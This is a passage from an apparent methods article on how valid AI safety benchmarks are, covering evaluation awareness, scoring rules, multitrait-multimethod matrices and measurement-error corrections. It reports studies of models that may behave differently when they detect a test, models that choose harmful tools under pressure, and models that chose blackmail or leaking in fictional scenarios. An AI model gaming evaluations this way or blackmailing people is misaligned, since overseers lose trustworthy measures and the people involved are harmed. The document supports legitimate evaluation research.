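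That share averaged 46.9% across models under full pressure. When asked, the models called the harmful tools unsafe more than 99% of the time on average, so ignorance doesn't explain their choices. Sehwag and colleagues also report that general capability was largely unrelated to the score, as one would hope. But whether a model notices harm during a task may still affect its score. Giving the harmful tool an innocent name, with its function and the warnings unchanged, raised the share for OpenAI's o4-mini from 15.8% to 59.3%. The increase could reflect a shallow aversion to harm or a failure to notice it, and the score alone can't distinguish between the two.

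### Recognising the test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave differently in each. If it behaves better when it detects a test, its score overstates how well it will behave in ordinary use. If more capable models also detect tests more often, scores will partly reflect capability, and training could raise a model's score just by making it better at spotting tests. A score can also understate how well a model will behave, since a model that recognizes a harmful request as a test may be less likely to refuse it.

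Studies disagree about whether recognition of tests grows with capability. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The probes' ability to tell tests from ordinary use increased with model size, following a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) disputes this because the probes' performance did not rise steadily with size within single model families. In two families, however, the layers where the probes worked best shifted steadily, from late in the network in small models to early in large ones.

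*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 open models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Twenty-four did better than chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans. A tenfold increase in model size added only about 0.07, while instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, added between 0.05 and 0.17. This makes a training method harder to judge, because the training itself may improve the model's ability to recognize tests.

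Some of this apparent recognition is only sensitivity to format. Test requests tend to be written in benchmark format, so Nayan and colleagues also used real requests in benchmark format and test requests in casual language. On these prompts, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to chance, and the best model reached only 0.622.

A model may also register the difference between test and deployment prompts without acting on it. Interpreting a safety score requires knowing whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes separated the two kinds of prompt in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Nayan and colleagues found that probes still scored above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that pushed the models' own answers below chance.

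Thirty-five models received the same harmful requests with different framings. On average, they complied with 18.0% of the plain requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. Calling the situation hypothetical made little difference on average but raised compliance by 30.1 percentage points in Qwen2 7B. Results for harmless control prompts sent twice unchanged differed by about 0.1 points on average, so noise in the procedure doesn't explain these shifts.

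Since "you are being graded" and "this is real" pushed in the same direction, the results don't fit a simple story in which models behave well only when watched. They do show that a safety score depends on the framing as well as on the request. The practical remedy is to measure the gap:

$$\text{gap} = |S_1 - S_2|$$

Here $S_1$ is a model's score on requests framed as a test, and $S_2$ is its score on the same requests framed realistically. If training raises $S_1$ but not $S_2$, the model's behaviour in ordinary use has probably not improved. A gap of zero between the scores is evidence only about the cues that the tester varied. All these measurements come from models with downloadable weights, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect is in the strongest proprietary models.

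### Scoring rules that reward a constant answer

A model can also score well by giving the same answer every time, if the scoring rule allows it. In R-Judge, another of the benchmarks in the audit, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

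$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a model answers "unsafe" every time, and a fraction $p$ of the records really are unsafe. It catches all of them, so recall is 1. A fraction $p$ of its labels are correct, so precision is $p$. Therefore:

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

In the version of R-Judge that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of 571 records are unsafe, so $p = 0.527$ and the constant answer scores 0.690. Five of the 21 real models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

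This happens because F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record as safe. Specificity measures that ability directly, as the share of safe records that a model labels safe. OpenAI's o3-mini had a specificity of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B labelled nearly everything unsafe and had a specificity of 0.04, yet its published figures also imply an F1 of about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, separates the two models. It is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama, which is close to the 0.5 a model would get by giving the same answer every time.

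This error inflates the scores of models that lean towards whichever answer the scoring rule favours. Training that made a model more suspicious of everything could raise its F1 without teaching it anything about danger. A good overall score with a very poor score on one of the two classes is a warning sign. Testers can guard against the error by calculating, before they run any model, the score for giving the same answer every time, and by reporting both false alarms and missed dangers.

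The choice of rule also changes how much a benchmark seems to measure capability. Wang and colleagues gave the models questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Across 20 models, the rank correlations with R-Judge were:

| R-Judge score | With MMLU | With GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Recall | +0.40 | +0.32 |
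| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

A model that called every record safe would have perfect specificity, so having the lowest correlations doesn't make specificity the "purest" safety measure. Balanced accuracy probably correlates with the exams because telling dangerous records from harmless ones is largely a skill. R-Judge may be a perfectly good test of that skill, but it isn't strong evidence about how a model would act.

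### Adjusting for capability across benchmarks

In the audit, Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether a developer could swap one agent-safety score for another when choosing a model. They ran the benchmarks' official code on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge gave usable results for 21 models, InjecAgent for 22 and AgentHarm for 19. AgentDojo, which like InjecAgent tests resistance to planted instructions, covered only five models, too few to draw conclusions from.

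The other three benchmarks ranked their 18 shared models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B was safest on AgentHarm but had the worst specificity on R-Judge. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so this doesn't invalidate any of them, but a single "agent safety" number depends heavily on which benchmark the developer picks.

In an early analysis of seven models, the disagreement looked like a trade-off. R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models that refused harmful tasks also flagged harmless records as dangerous. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between specificity and MMLU had been just as misleading, at 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for 20. The 18-model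 result is also unstable, because leaving out one developer's models could shift the correlation to between −0.22 and +0.39.

They then tested whether safety scores predict other behaviour after controlling for capability. They ranked the models on a safety score, an outcome, and a capability score made from MMLU and GPQA. To compute a partial correlation, they used a straight-line fit to predict the safety and outcome rankings from the capability ranking, subtracted those predictions, and correlated what was left. The outcomes were success on 40 retail tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusing forbidden requests under three jailbreak prompts.

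| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (unadjusted) | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

The +0.72 correlation is the one clear result. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, but AgentHarm involves tools and the jailbreak test uses only text, so the correlation is convergent evidence across different forms of test. Failed attempts don't seem to explain it, because it only fell to +0.67 when Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with the refusal rate. But it is based on 19 models. Two others had no usable AgentHarm result, and if both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would have dropped to +0.46, with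 an uncertainty range that includes zero.

The small correlations with task success are weak discriminant evidence that the safety scores don't measure competence at getting things done. With 18 models, a correlation has to be about 0.62 before a study has an 80% chance of detecting it, so a real correlation of 0.4 would usually go unnoticed. The adjustment also removes only what MMLU and GPQA capture, which is mostly knowledge and reasoning about exam questions. The adjusted scores could still reflect skill with tools, the kind of competence most likely to affect an agent's score.

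Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones were more inclined to blackmail or leak, but even this unadjusted link weakened when Wang and colleagues added newer models in July 2026. The correlation shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 across 40 models, with wide uncertainty around both figures. Models with similar exam scores also behaved very differently. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, DeepSeek-V3 in roughly 81% and o3-mini in 1%, although DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini had about the same capability score.

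## Building a multitrait-multimethod matrix for alignment and capability tests

The clearest result of that audit, the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test, is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly each test correlates with tests of other traits. Campbell and Fiske designed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to show all these correlations together, and they warn that a single correlation between two tests of the same trait is deceptive without the others.

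### Four kinds of correlation and four criteria

Every test in the matrix combines a trait with a method. Two scores can therefore share both, one or neither, which gives four kinds of correlation:

| The two scores share | Example | Technical name |
|---|---|---|
| Trait and method | Two halves of one multiple-choice honesty test | Monotrait-monomethod (reliability) |
| Trait only | Honesty by multiple choice, honesty by free text | Monotrait-heteromethod (validity) |
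| Method only | Honesty and reasoning, both by multiple choice | Heterotrait-monomethod |
| Neither | Honesty by multiple choice, reasoning by free text | Heterotrait-heteromethod |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for a good measure:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to make further work worthwhile.
2. That correlation should be higher than either measure's correlations with other traits measured by the other method.
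3. It should also be higher than either measure's correlations with other traits measured by its own method.
4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whichever methods the tester compares.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity and the others discriminant validity. Under the second, two measures of the same trait must correlate more strongly with each other than with measures that differ in both trait and format. Campbell and Fiske admit that this sounds too obvious to need stating, but many published tests failed it. They expected most psychological tests to fall short of the third, which is harder to meet because a shared format raises the correlation between different traits.

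In one of their examples, from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on honesty, courtesy, poise and school drive, and a word-association test supplied a second measure of each trait. The children's ratings of honesty correlated at 0.78 with their ratings of school drive, almost as high as the honesty ratings' own reliability of 0.80, but at only 0.12 with honesty on the word-association test. The likely explanation is a halo effect, in which each child had a general opinion of a classmate and applied it to every trait.

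### The case of social intelligence

The best-known failure concerns a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Thorndike correlated its subtests with those of a test of mental alertness, which was closer to an ordinary intelligence test. Campbell and Fiske picked three subtests from each and matched them by activity. The social test asked people to remember names and faces, showed whether they had a sense of humour, and asked them to recognise mental states. The alertness test had subtests of learning, comprehension and vocabulary. Treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as three methods gives these correlations:

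| Methods compared | Social with social | Alertness with alertness | Social with alertness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and comprehension | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29, 0.31 |
| Memory and vocabulary | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.30, 0.35 |
| Comprehension and vocabulary | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.35, 0.40 |

On average, the social subtests correlated slightly less with each other than with alertness subtests that used a different activity. When the activity was the same, the correlations between social intelligence and alertness were higher still, at 0.31, 0.48 and 0.47. The data gave no reason to think that the social subtests shared anything beyond general mental ability. Someone who saw only the "social with social" column might miss this and report modest but encouraging agreement.

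That is weaker than showing that social intelligence doesn't exist. The published matrix doesn't include reliabilities, and noisy social subtests would lower the correlations in the first column most, because both subtests in each pair would be noisy. Thorndike also hadn't planned the study as a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

Campbell and Fiske then rearranged the same 15 correlations, with memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the methods. Comprehension (0.48) and vocabulary (0.47) now showed some validity because both were higher than every correlation between subtests that shared neither activity nor content, but memory (0.31) was not. The same data can therefore support or undermine a test, depending on which feature the tester treats as the trait.

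### Designing the matrix

For a developer with a new honesty test, the smallest useful matrix has three traits and two methods, which makes six tests.

The matrix should include at least one capability, because competence is the main rival explanation for a good honesty score. It should also include at least two dispositions. If it contained only honesty and reasoning, a test that measured caution could pass as an honesty test, because caution differs from reasoning too. The matrix can only show that a trait differs from the other traits in it, so comparisons with similar traits are the most informative. Campbell and Fiske give the example of social poise, which is easy to distinguish from an interest in art but should also be distinct from leadership. They recommend including at least two traits that should be unrelated. If those traits correlate even when the methods differ, the methods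 may overlap.

The methods should differ as much as the traits allow. In another of Campbell and Fiske's examples, people answered verbal and pictorial questions about mechanical and electrical facts. One analyst attributed 61% of the systematic variation to a general factor, about 21% to the form of the questions and about 11% to their content. Nobody could tell whether the general factor was practical knowledge or skill at taking tests, because both forms were multiple choice.

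Multiple choice and judged free text are a reasonable pair of methods for language models because they differ in whether the model chooses or writes its answer and in who marks it. A task scored by its end state would make a good third method. Asking a model to describe itself is a poor substitute for any of them, as Contreras (2026) found in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Contreras gave 25 models a questionnaire about their own tendencies, such as over-refusal and hedging, and grouped the answers into five dispositions. Then 151 people and three model judges rated the models' responses to ordinary requests. The questionnaire results correlated with the people's ratings at only 0.09 on average, while the people's and judges' ratings correlated at 0.51.

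It makes sense to have people grade at least a sample of the free text, because model judges can rate it differently. In the same study, questionnaire scores for responsiveness (roughly, how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request) correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A tester who used only questionnaires and judges would have reported good convergence between two different methods. With 25 models this could still be chance, and Contreras calls it suggestive. The judges' ratings of verbosity also followed word count much more closely than people's did (0.87 against 0.44).

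Every trait needs a test in every method. If a developer measured reasoning only by multiple choice and honesty only by free text, a low correlation between them might reflect nothing more than the change of format. Existing benchmarks don't form a crossed design, so Desai and colleagues had to adapt the criteria to study them. A developer writing new tests can fill every cell:

| | Multiple choice | Judged free text |
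|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Given a reason to lie, the model picks which of four statements to send; a program compares the choice with its neutral answer | Given a reason to lie, the model writes the statement; a judge compares it with its neutral answer |
| Refusal | The model chooses whether to help with each of a mixed set of harmful and harmless requests | The model replies to similar requests; a judge records whether it helped |
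| Reasoning | The model picks the solution to a problem | The model writes a solution; a judge checks it against the key |

Each answer should count towards only one score. Campbell and Fiske attributed part of the method effect in one personality inventory to items scored on several scales, because the same chance errors then entered all of those scales. For example, a reply to a dangerous question shouldn't raise both the refusal score and the honesty score.

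Before computing any correlations, the developer should make a higher score mean more of the trait on every test. Otherwise a refusal rate and an attack success rate could agree perfectly and correlate at −1. Direction also matters within a test. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed with opposite statements, such as "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". They converted answers on a five-point scale to a common direction by subtracting the reversed items from 6, then measured the gap:

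$$a = \bar{s}_{\text{direct}} - \bar{s}_{\text{reversed}}$$

Here $\bar{s}_{\text{direct}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{reversed}}$ are a respondent's average scores on the two kinds of item after the conversion. Someone who strongly agreed with everything would score 5 on the direct items and 1 on the reversed ones, a gap of 4. The average gap was near zero for humans, 0.6 for GPT-4, and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. If the honest answer to every item on an honesty test were "yes", this tendency to agree would raise a model's score. Making "yes" the honest answer on half the items cancels out the effect.

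A measure that seems sensible can still correlate negatively with the trait it is meant to measure. Contreras counted refusal phrases as an objective sign of guardedness, but the models that people rated as more guarded used fewer of them (a correlation of −0.42), so Contreras did not interpret the measure.

The choice of models affects every number in the matrix. If all of them refuse nearly every harmful request, refusal scores hardly vary and their correlations shrink. If two tests are linearly related, selecting models that halve the spread of scores on one test would lower a correlation of 0.49 to about 0.27. Campbell and Fiske think the problem is worse when only some traits lose range, as would happen with models that differ widely in reasoning but have all had similar refusal training. Including models from tiny to the very largest creates the opposite problem, because size affects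 so many scores that nearly everything correlates.

Models from the same family also share architecture and training data. Differences between families could therefore produce an entire correlation, a risk that *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) raises for its own comparisons. One check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out each developer in turn. When Contreras did this with 17 developers, the five dispositions changed little, except for verbosity, which changed considerably without OpenAI's four models.

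Each test needs a reliability estimate, from repeated runs or from random halves of its items, because noise in a test can look like a method effect. If the free-text honesty test is noisy, its correlation with the multiple-choice honesty test falls while the correlations among the multiple-choice tests don't change, so the format seems to matter more than it does. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) adds checks on how much of each scale the scores cover, how many scores are at the very top or bottom, and how much of the variation is between models.

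Reliabilities also make it possible to interpret a failure. Contreras estimated the reliability of people's guardedness ratings at 0.62, so the questionnaire's correlation with them could have been as high as about 0.78. It was −0.14, which noise can't plausibly explain. When two measures of a trait don't agree, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering three possibilities: neither measure is adequate, one of them measures something else, or the trait isn't a single thing.

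### A worked example

Suppose the developer runs the six tests on a large set of models and gets these invented correlations, with reliabilities in brackets and the same-trait correlations in bold:

| | Honesty, choice | Refusal, choice | Reasoning, choice | Honesty, text | Refusal, text | Reasoning, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, choice | (0.74) | | | | | |
| Refusal, choice | 0.35 | (0.74) | | | | |
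| Reasoning, choice | 0.59 | 0.25 | (0.74) | | | |
| Honesty, text | **0.49** | 0.10 | 0.34 | (0.74) | | |
| Refusal, text | 0.10 | **0.49** | 0.00 | 0.35 | (0.74) | |
| Reasoning, text | 0.34 | 0.00 | **0.49** | 0.59 | 0.25 | (0.74) |

All three traits meet the first criterion, because each correlates at 0.49 with itself across formats. They also meet the second, because no correlation between different traits in different formats is above 0.34. The fourth holds too, because honesty and reasoning are always the most closely correlated pair, followed by honesty and refusal, then refusal and reasoning.

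Honesty fails the third criterion because its multiple-choice score correlates at 0.59 with multiple-choice reasoning but at only 0.49 with free-text honesty. A model's multiple-choice reasoning score therefore predicts its multiple-choice honesty score better than its free-text honesty score does. Reasoning fails against honesty for the same reason. Refusal passes because its highest same-format correlation is 0.35. With real data, the developer would also need a statistical test to check that the gap between 0.59 and 0.49 is more than chance.

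The invented numbers follow from a simple rule, which shows where the failure comes from. Each score is a mixture of trait, method and error:

$$X = 0.7\,T + 0.5\,M + e$$

Here $T$ and $M$ each have a variance of 1, $X$ also has a variance of 1, and traits, methods and errors are all unrelated to one another. Any competence that enters the honesty score appears as a correlation between the honesty and reasoning traits. The correlation between two different tests is then:

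$$r = 0.49\,\rho + 0.25\,s$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two traits, which is 1 if they are the same trait, and $s$ is 1 if the tests share a format and 0 if they don't. I set $\rho$ to 0.7 for honesty and reasoning, 0.2 for honesty and refusal, and 0 for refusal and reasoning. For honesty and reasoning in the same format, the formula gives $0.49 \times 0.7 + 0.25 = 0.59$.

The failure therefore comes from both the close relation between the traits, which contributes 0.34 to the same-format correlation, and the shared format, which contributes 0.25. Reducing the weight of the format from 0.5 to 0.3 would lower the same-format correlation to 0.43, and honesty would pass. But the two traits would still correlate at 0.7, so passing all four criteria doesn't show that an honesty score is independent of competence. In this example, the developer can calculate that correlation by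 dividing 0.34 by 0.49.

The 0.7 may arise because competence affects the honesty score in both formats, or because the more capable models in the set really are more honest. To find out which, the developer could rescore both honesty tests on only the questions each model can answer. If the 0.34 then falls towards zero, much of it probably came from knowledge.

In this example, an incomplete design could hide that honesty is much more closely related to reasoning than to refusal. If the developer tested honesty and refusal only in free text and reasoning only by multiple choice, honesty would correlate at 0.35 with refusal and 0.34 with reasoning, although the underlying correlations are 0.2 and 0.7.

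### Models, checkpoints and personas as subjects

In psychology, the subjects of a matrix are usually people. For language models, they could be separate models, checkpoints (copies of one model saved at successive points in training) or personas (characters that one model plays when prompted).

Separate models are the right subjects for judging a benchmark, but they are also the scarcest. Related models add less information than the same number of unrelated models.

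Checkpoints are easier to collect, but most skills improve during training, so two unrelated tests can correlate strongly just because both scores rise over time. Combining several training runs only partly helps, because different models learn skills in a somewhat similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which roughly 100 tasks emerged and found rank correlations from 0.28 to 0.87 between pairs of models.

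Personas can supply thousands of subjects from a single model. The main precedent is *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, by Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, which later appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They tested 18 models on the Big Five traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The two methods were questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. For each model, they combined 50 short biographies ("I like to remodel homes") with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale, which gave 1,250 profiles. The model answered both questionnaires under each profile, one item at a time.

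They asked for an average correlation of at least 0.60 between the two measures of the same trait. They also required this to exceed the average size of the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40. Seven of the 18 models passed both tests. Some of the results were:

| Model | Different trait, different questionnaire | Same trait, different questionnaire | Advantage of same trait |
|---|---|---|---|
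| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| PaLM 62B (no instruction tuning) | 0.29 | 0.05 | −0.24 |

These comparisons correspond to the first two of Campbell and Fiske's criteria. They don't test whether a trait's scores from the two methods correlate more strongly with each other than with scores for other traits on the same questionnaire. The two methods are also very similar, because in both the model rates statements about itself.

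Serapio-García and colleagues recognised the second problem and added a method less similar to a questionnaire. They had four models write social media posts in the voice of 2,250 profiles, then used separate software to estimate personality from the text. Questionnaire and text scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the profiles explicitly described the intended personality, for example as "extremely" talkative or "a bit" timid. A model that followed the description in both tasks would produce a high correlation whatever its own dispositions were. Contreras's average of 0.09 came from different questionnaires and traits, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.67, but the gap is what one would expect if a prompted persona's scores agree across methods mainly because both tasks use the same prompt.

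A more basic objection is that personas aren't a population. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers haven't settled whether a language model is one individual or a population from which each prompt draws a member. When they gave three models 100 personas each, none of the models reproduced the five-factor structure that the same questionnaire shows in people. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that their personas lack the random individual variation that factor analysis needs. Their 1,250 profiles reuse 50 biographies 25 times each, so they carry much less independent information than 1,250 people would. The profiles also use matching wordings on both questionnaires, so a wording that nudged a model towards high ratings could raise both scores.

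The effect of a persona also varies by model. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), differences between personas accounted for about 50% of the variation in measured features of the writing for Qwen3-4B, but only 17% for MiniMax-M2-Her. The rest was variation between repeated samples of the same persona. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) replaces the written description with a trained numerical setting, fitted to human personality scores, to avoid sensitivity to wording. The subjects are still variants of a model rather than separate models.

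The personality results improved with model size and instruction tuning, which suggests that playing a character consistently is partly a skill. For alignment tests, a matrix built from honest and dishonest personas could show whether two honesty tests respond to the same instruction, but not whether they rank different models by how honest they are without such an instruction.

### A geometric version

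Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose a matrix that measures method effects within a single model. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, gives each answer a position in space. The tester then changes the wording, the language or the assigned persona and measures how far the answer moves. Sakhawat and colleagues treat the movement as the sum of a trait part, a method part and error. For $V$ paraphrases of a question, with answers at positions $o_v$ and an average position $\bar{o}$, their paraphrase instability score is:

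$$\text{PIS} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\lVert o_v - \bar{o}\rVert$$

If four paraphrases put the answers at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, each answer is 1.41 from the centre, so the score is 1.41. If the model's average answers in English and Bengali are 4.2 apart, dividing by 1.41 gives about 3, so changing the language moves the answer about three times as far as rephrasing typically does. The framework groups its nine measures into three dimensions: instability, position (how close the answers are to a chosen target) and coverage (how wide a range of views they express).

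Sakhawat and colleagues add a useful way to estimate the effect of wording or language without a large set of models, and to compare it with the model's ordinary variability. But they don't fill in their matrix with data, so their claim that the three dimensions are independent remains untested. They also treat movement under paraphrasing as both a method effect and evidence of a trait (instability), which blurs the distinction between method and trait that the matrix is supposed to draw. Any flaw in the embedding model would affect all the distances. They exclude logic, arithmetic and code because a one-character change can reverse the meaning of a formula or a program. This rules out many of the reasoning tests a developer would want to compare with honesty.

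## Testing whether two measured traits are distinct

In the invented matrix, honesty and reasoning correlated at 0.59 when both tests were multiple choice and at 0.34 when the formats differed. Random error pulls both correlations towards zero, and the shared format raises the first, so neither number measures how closely the two traits are related.

In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Rönkkö and Cho (2022) say that two measures meant for different traits have discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring different things. They proposed this definition after reviewing papers in three management and psychology journals, where most researchers used the term without defining it. Some used it to mean that a test measured only its own trait, and others used it to mean that two traits could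 be distinguished in the data.

Two traits can be distinct but overlap heavily, so an honesty test can meet the definition of discriminant validity and still measure a lot of competence. If honesty and reasoning correlate at 0.70 after correction for measurement error, few psychologists would call them the same trait, but they share about half their variance ($0.7^2 = 0.49$).

### Correcting for random error

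Random errors that are unrelated to everything else add to the spread of each score but not to the way two scores vary together. They therefore shrink the correlation between the stable parts of the scores, $\rho$, by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. Dividing by that square root undoes the shrinkage:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_X \times \text{rel}_Y}}$$

This is the correction for attenuation, which Charles Spearman published in 1904. Both multiple-choice tests in the invented matrix have a reliability of 0.74, so the corrected correlation between honesty and reasoning is $0.59/0.74 = 0.80$.

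That estimate is too high, since the example was built with a true correlation of 0.70. Reliability counts everything that repeats from one run to the next, and the effect of the format repeats too. In the example, the trait supplies 0.49 of each score's variance and the format supplies 0.25, which together make up the 0.74. The corrected figure is therefore a weighted average of the correlation between the traits, 0.70, and the correlation of the format with itself, which is 1:

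$$\frac{0.49 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 1}{0.49 + 0.25} = 0.80$$

The distortion is larger for traits that have less in common. Refusal and reasoning are unrelated in the example, but the corrected correlation between their multiple-choice scores is $0.25/0.74 = 0.34$.

Comparing across formats avoids this. If multiple choice and free text have nothing in common, the format's effect behaves like noise, and the right divisor is the trait's share of the variance alone. The correlation of each trait with itself across formats estimates that share. With H for honesty, R for reasoning, c for choice and t for text:

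$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{r_{Hc,Rt} \times r_{Ht,Rc}}}{\sqrt{r_{Hc,Ht} \times r_{Rc,Rt}}} = \frac{0.34}{0.49} = 0.70$$

(The 0.34 is 0.343 before rounding.) A developer who tested only by multiple choice would have reported 0.80 and could not have noticed the error.

Before using either formula, the developer has to decide what counts as error. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, compared language models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and averaged each model's results over 16 combinations of wording and answer order. Llama 3.2 3B led Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no worked examples in the prompt, but trailed it by 16.6 points with two. Rerunning the test in only one of those settings could give almost identical scores every time, and so a high reliability, even though the models' ranking depends on the setting. Li and Ni recommend averaging over features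 that a reported result wouldn't mention, such as answer order, and reporting results separately for features that it would mention, such as the number of worked examples.

The reliability must also be that of the score the developer uses. If one run has a reliability of 0.74 and the score is an average of three runs, the score's reliability is about 0.90, so dividing by 0.74 would correct too much.

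### When the correction misleads

The textbook correction for measurement error divides by a number computed from the measures' estimated reliabilities, so it can give impossible correlations when that number is small and uncertain. Li and Ni correlated two measures of how hard a training image is for a neural network to learn, each averaged over two training runs, within each of the 100 classes of a standard image dataset. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative. In 70 of the classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in size, and the largest was about 24,000. They also proved that using separate runs for the correlation and for the reliabilities still leaves the expected squared error infinite.

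Their remedy is to correct only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper end of each reliability's confidence interval. The first step suits an honesty test well, but the second needs care because a larger divisor gives a smaller correlation. That makes it harder to show that two measures are related, but easier for a developer to show that honesty and reasoning are distinct.

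A smaller difficulty is that the correction for measurement error is exact for Pearson's correlation but only approximate for rank correlations, which suit benchmarks better in other respects (*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, 2026). The correction also widens the uncertainty when reliabilities are low. The usual confidence interval for published summary results omits part of that uncertainty because, according to *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* (2026), it treats the estimated reliabilities as known constants. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* notes that correction doesn't improve the tests' predictive power and that corrected and uncorrected correlations aren't directly comparable. A paper that corrects the correlation between two honesty tests but not their correlation with a science exam would make honesty look more distinct than it is.

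### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

A popular alternative works from the correlations between single questions. Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt (2015), in *A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling*, proposed dividing the average correlation between questions on different tests by the typical correlation between questions on the same test:

$$\text{HTMT} = \frac{\bar r_{XY}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{XX} \times \bar r_{YY}}}$$

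Suppose an honesty test and a reasoning test have ten questions each. Across models, two questions from the same test correlate at 0.30 on average, and two from different tests at 0.24. The ratio of the between-test correlation to the within-test correlation is $0.24/0.30 = 0.80$. If questions from different tests correlated as strongly as questions from the same test, the ratio would be 1.

Rönkkö and Cho proved that this ratio is the correction for attenuation in another form. With $k$ questions per test, each scaled to a variance of 1, the total score on a test has a variance of $k(1 + (k-1)\bar r_{XX})$, and the two totals have a covariance of $k^2\,\bar r_{XY}$. In the example, the totals therefore correlate at $24/37 = 0.65$. The standard formula for reliability, if all questions are equally good, is:

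$$\text{rel}_X = \frac{k\,\bar r_{XX}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r_{XX}} = \frac{3}{3.7} = 0.81$$

Dividing 0.65 by 0.81 gives 0.80 again. The terms in $k$ cancel whatever the numbers are, so the two methods always agree.

The ratio needs only one method, although its name suggests a multitrait-multimethod matrix. For two multiple-choice tests, it overstates the overlap in the same way as the one-format correction. It also assumes that every question reflects its trait equally well, which is unlikely for most benchmarks. Rönkkö and Cho simulated tests with one strong, one middling and one weak question and a true correlation of 0.80 between the traits. With 250 respondents, the ratio averaged 0.88. As the sample grew, the confidence intervals narrowed around the wrong value, and the share of simulations in which the 95% interval contained the true value fell from 86% with 50 respondents to 45% with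 1,000.

### Confirmatory factor analysis and its cutoffs

Confirmatory factor analysis does not assume that all questions are equally good measures. The analyst states in advance which questions depend on which factor, and software finds the loadings and factor correlations that best reproduce the observed correlations. Because each question has its own error term, the estimated correlation between two factors is corrected for measurement error. In the simulation where the ratio was misleading, the estimates from this method averaged 0.80, the true value.

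For the honesty test, the developer would take these steps:

1. Split each test into at least three questions or groups of questions.
2. Specify a statistical model in which the honesty parts load on one factor and the reasoning parts on another, with both factors' variances fixed at 1 so that their covariance is a correlation.
3. Check that the statistical model fits the data.
4. Read off the correlation between the factors and its 95% confidence interval.

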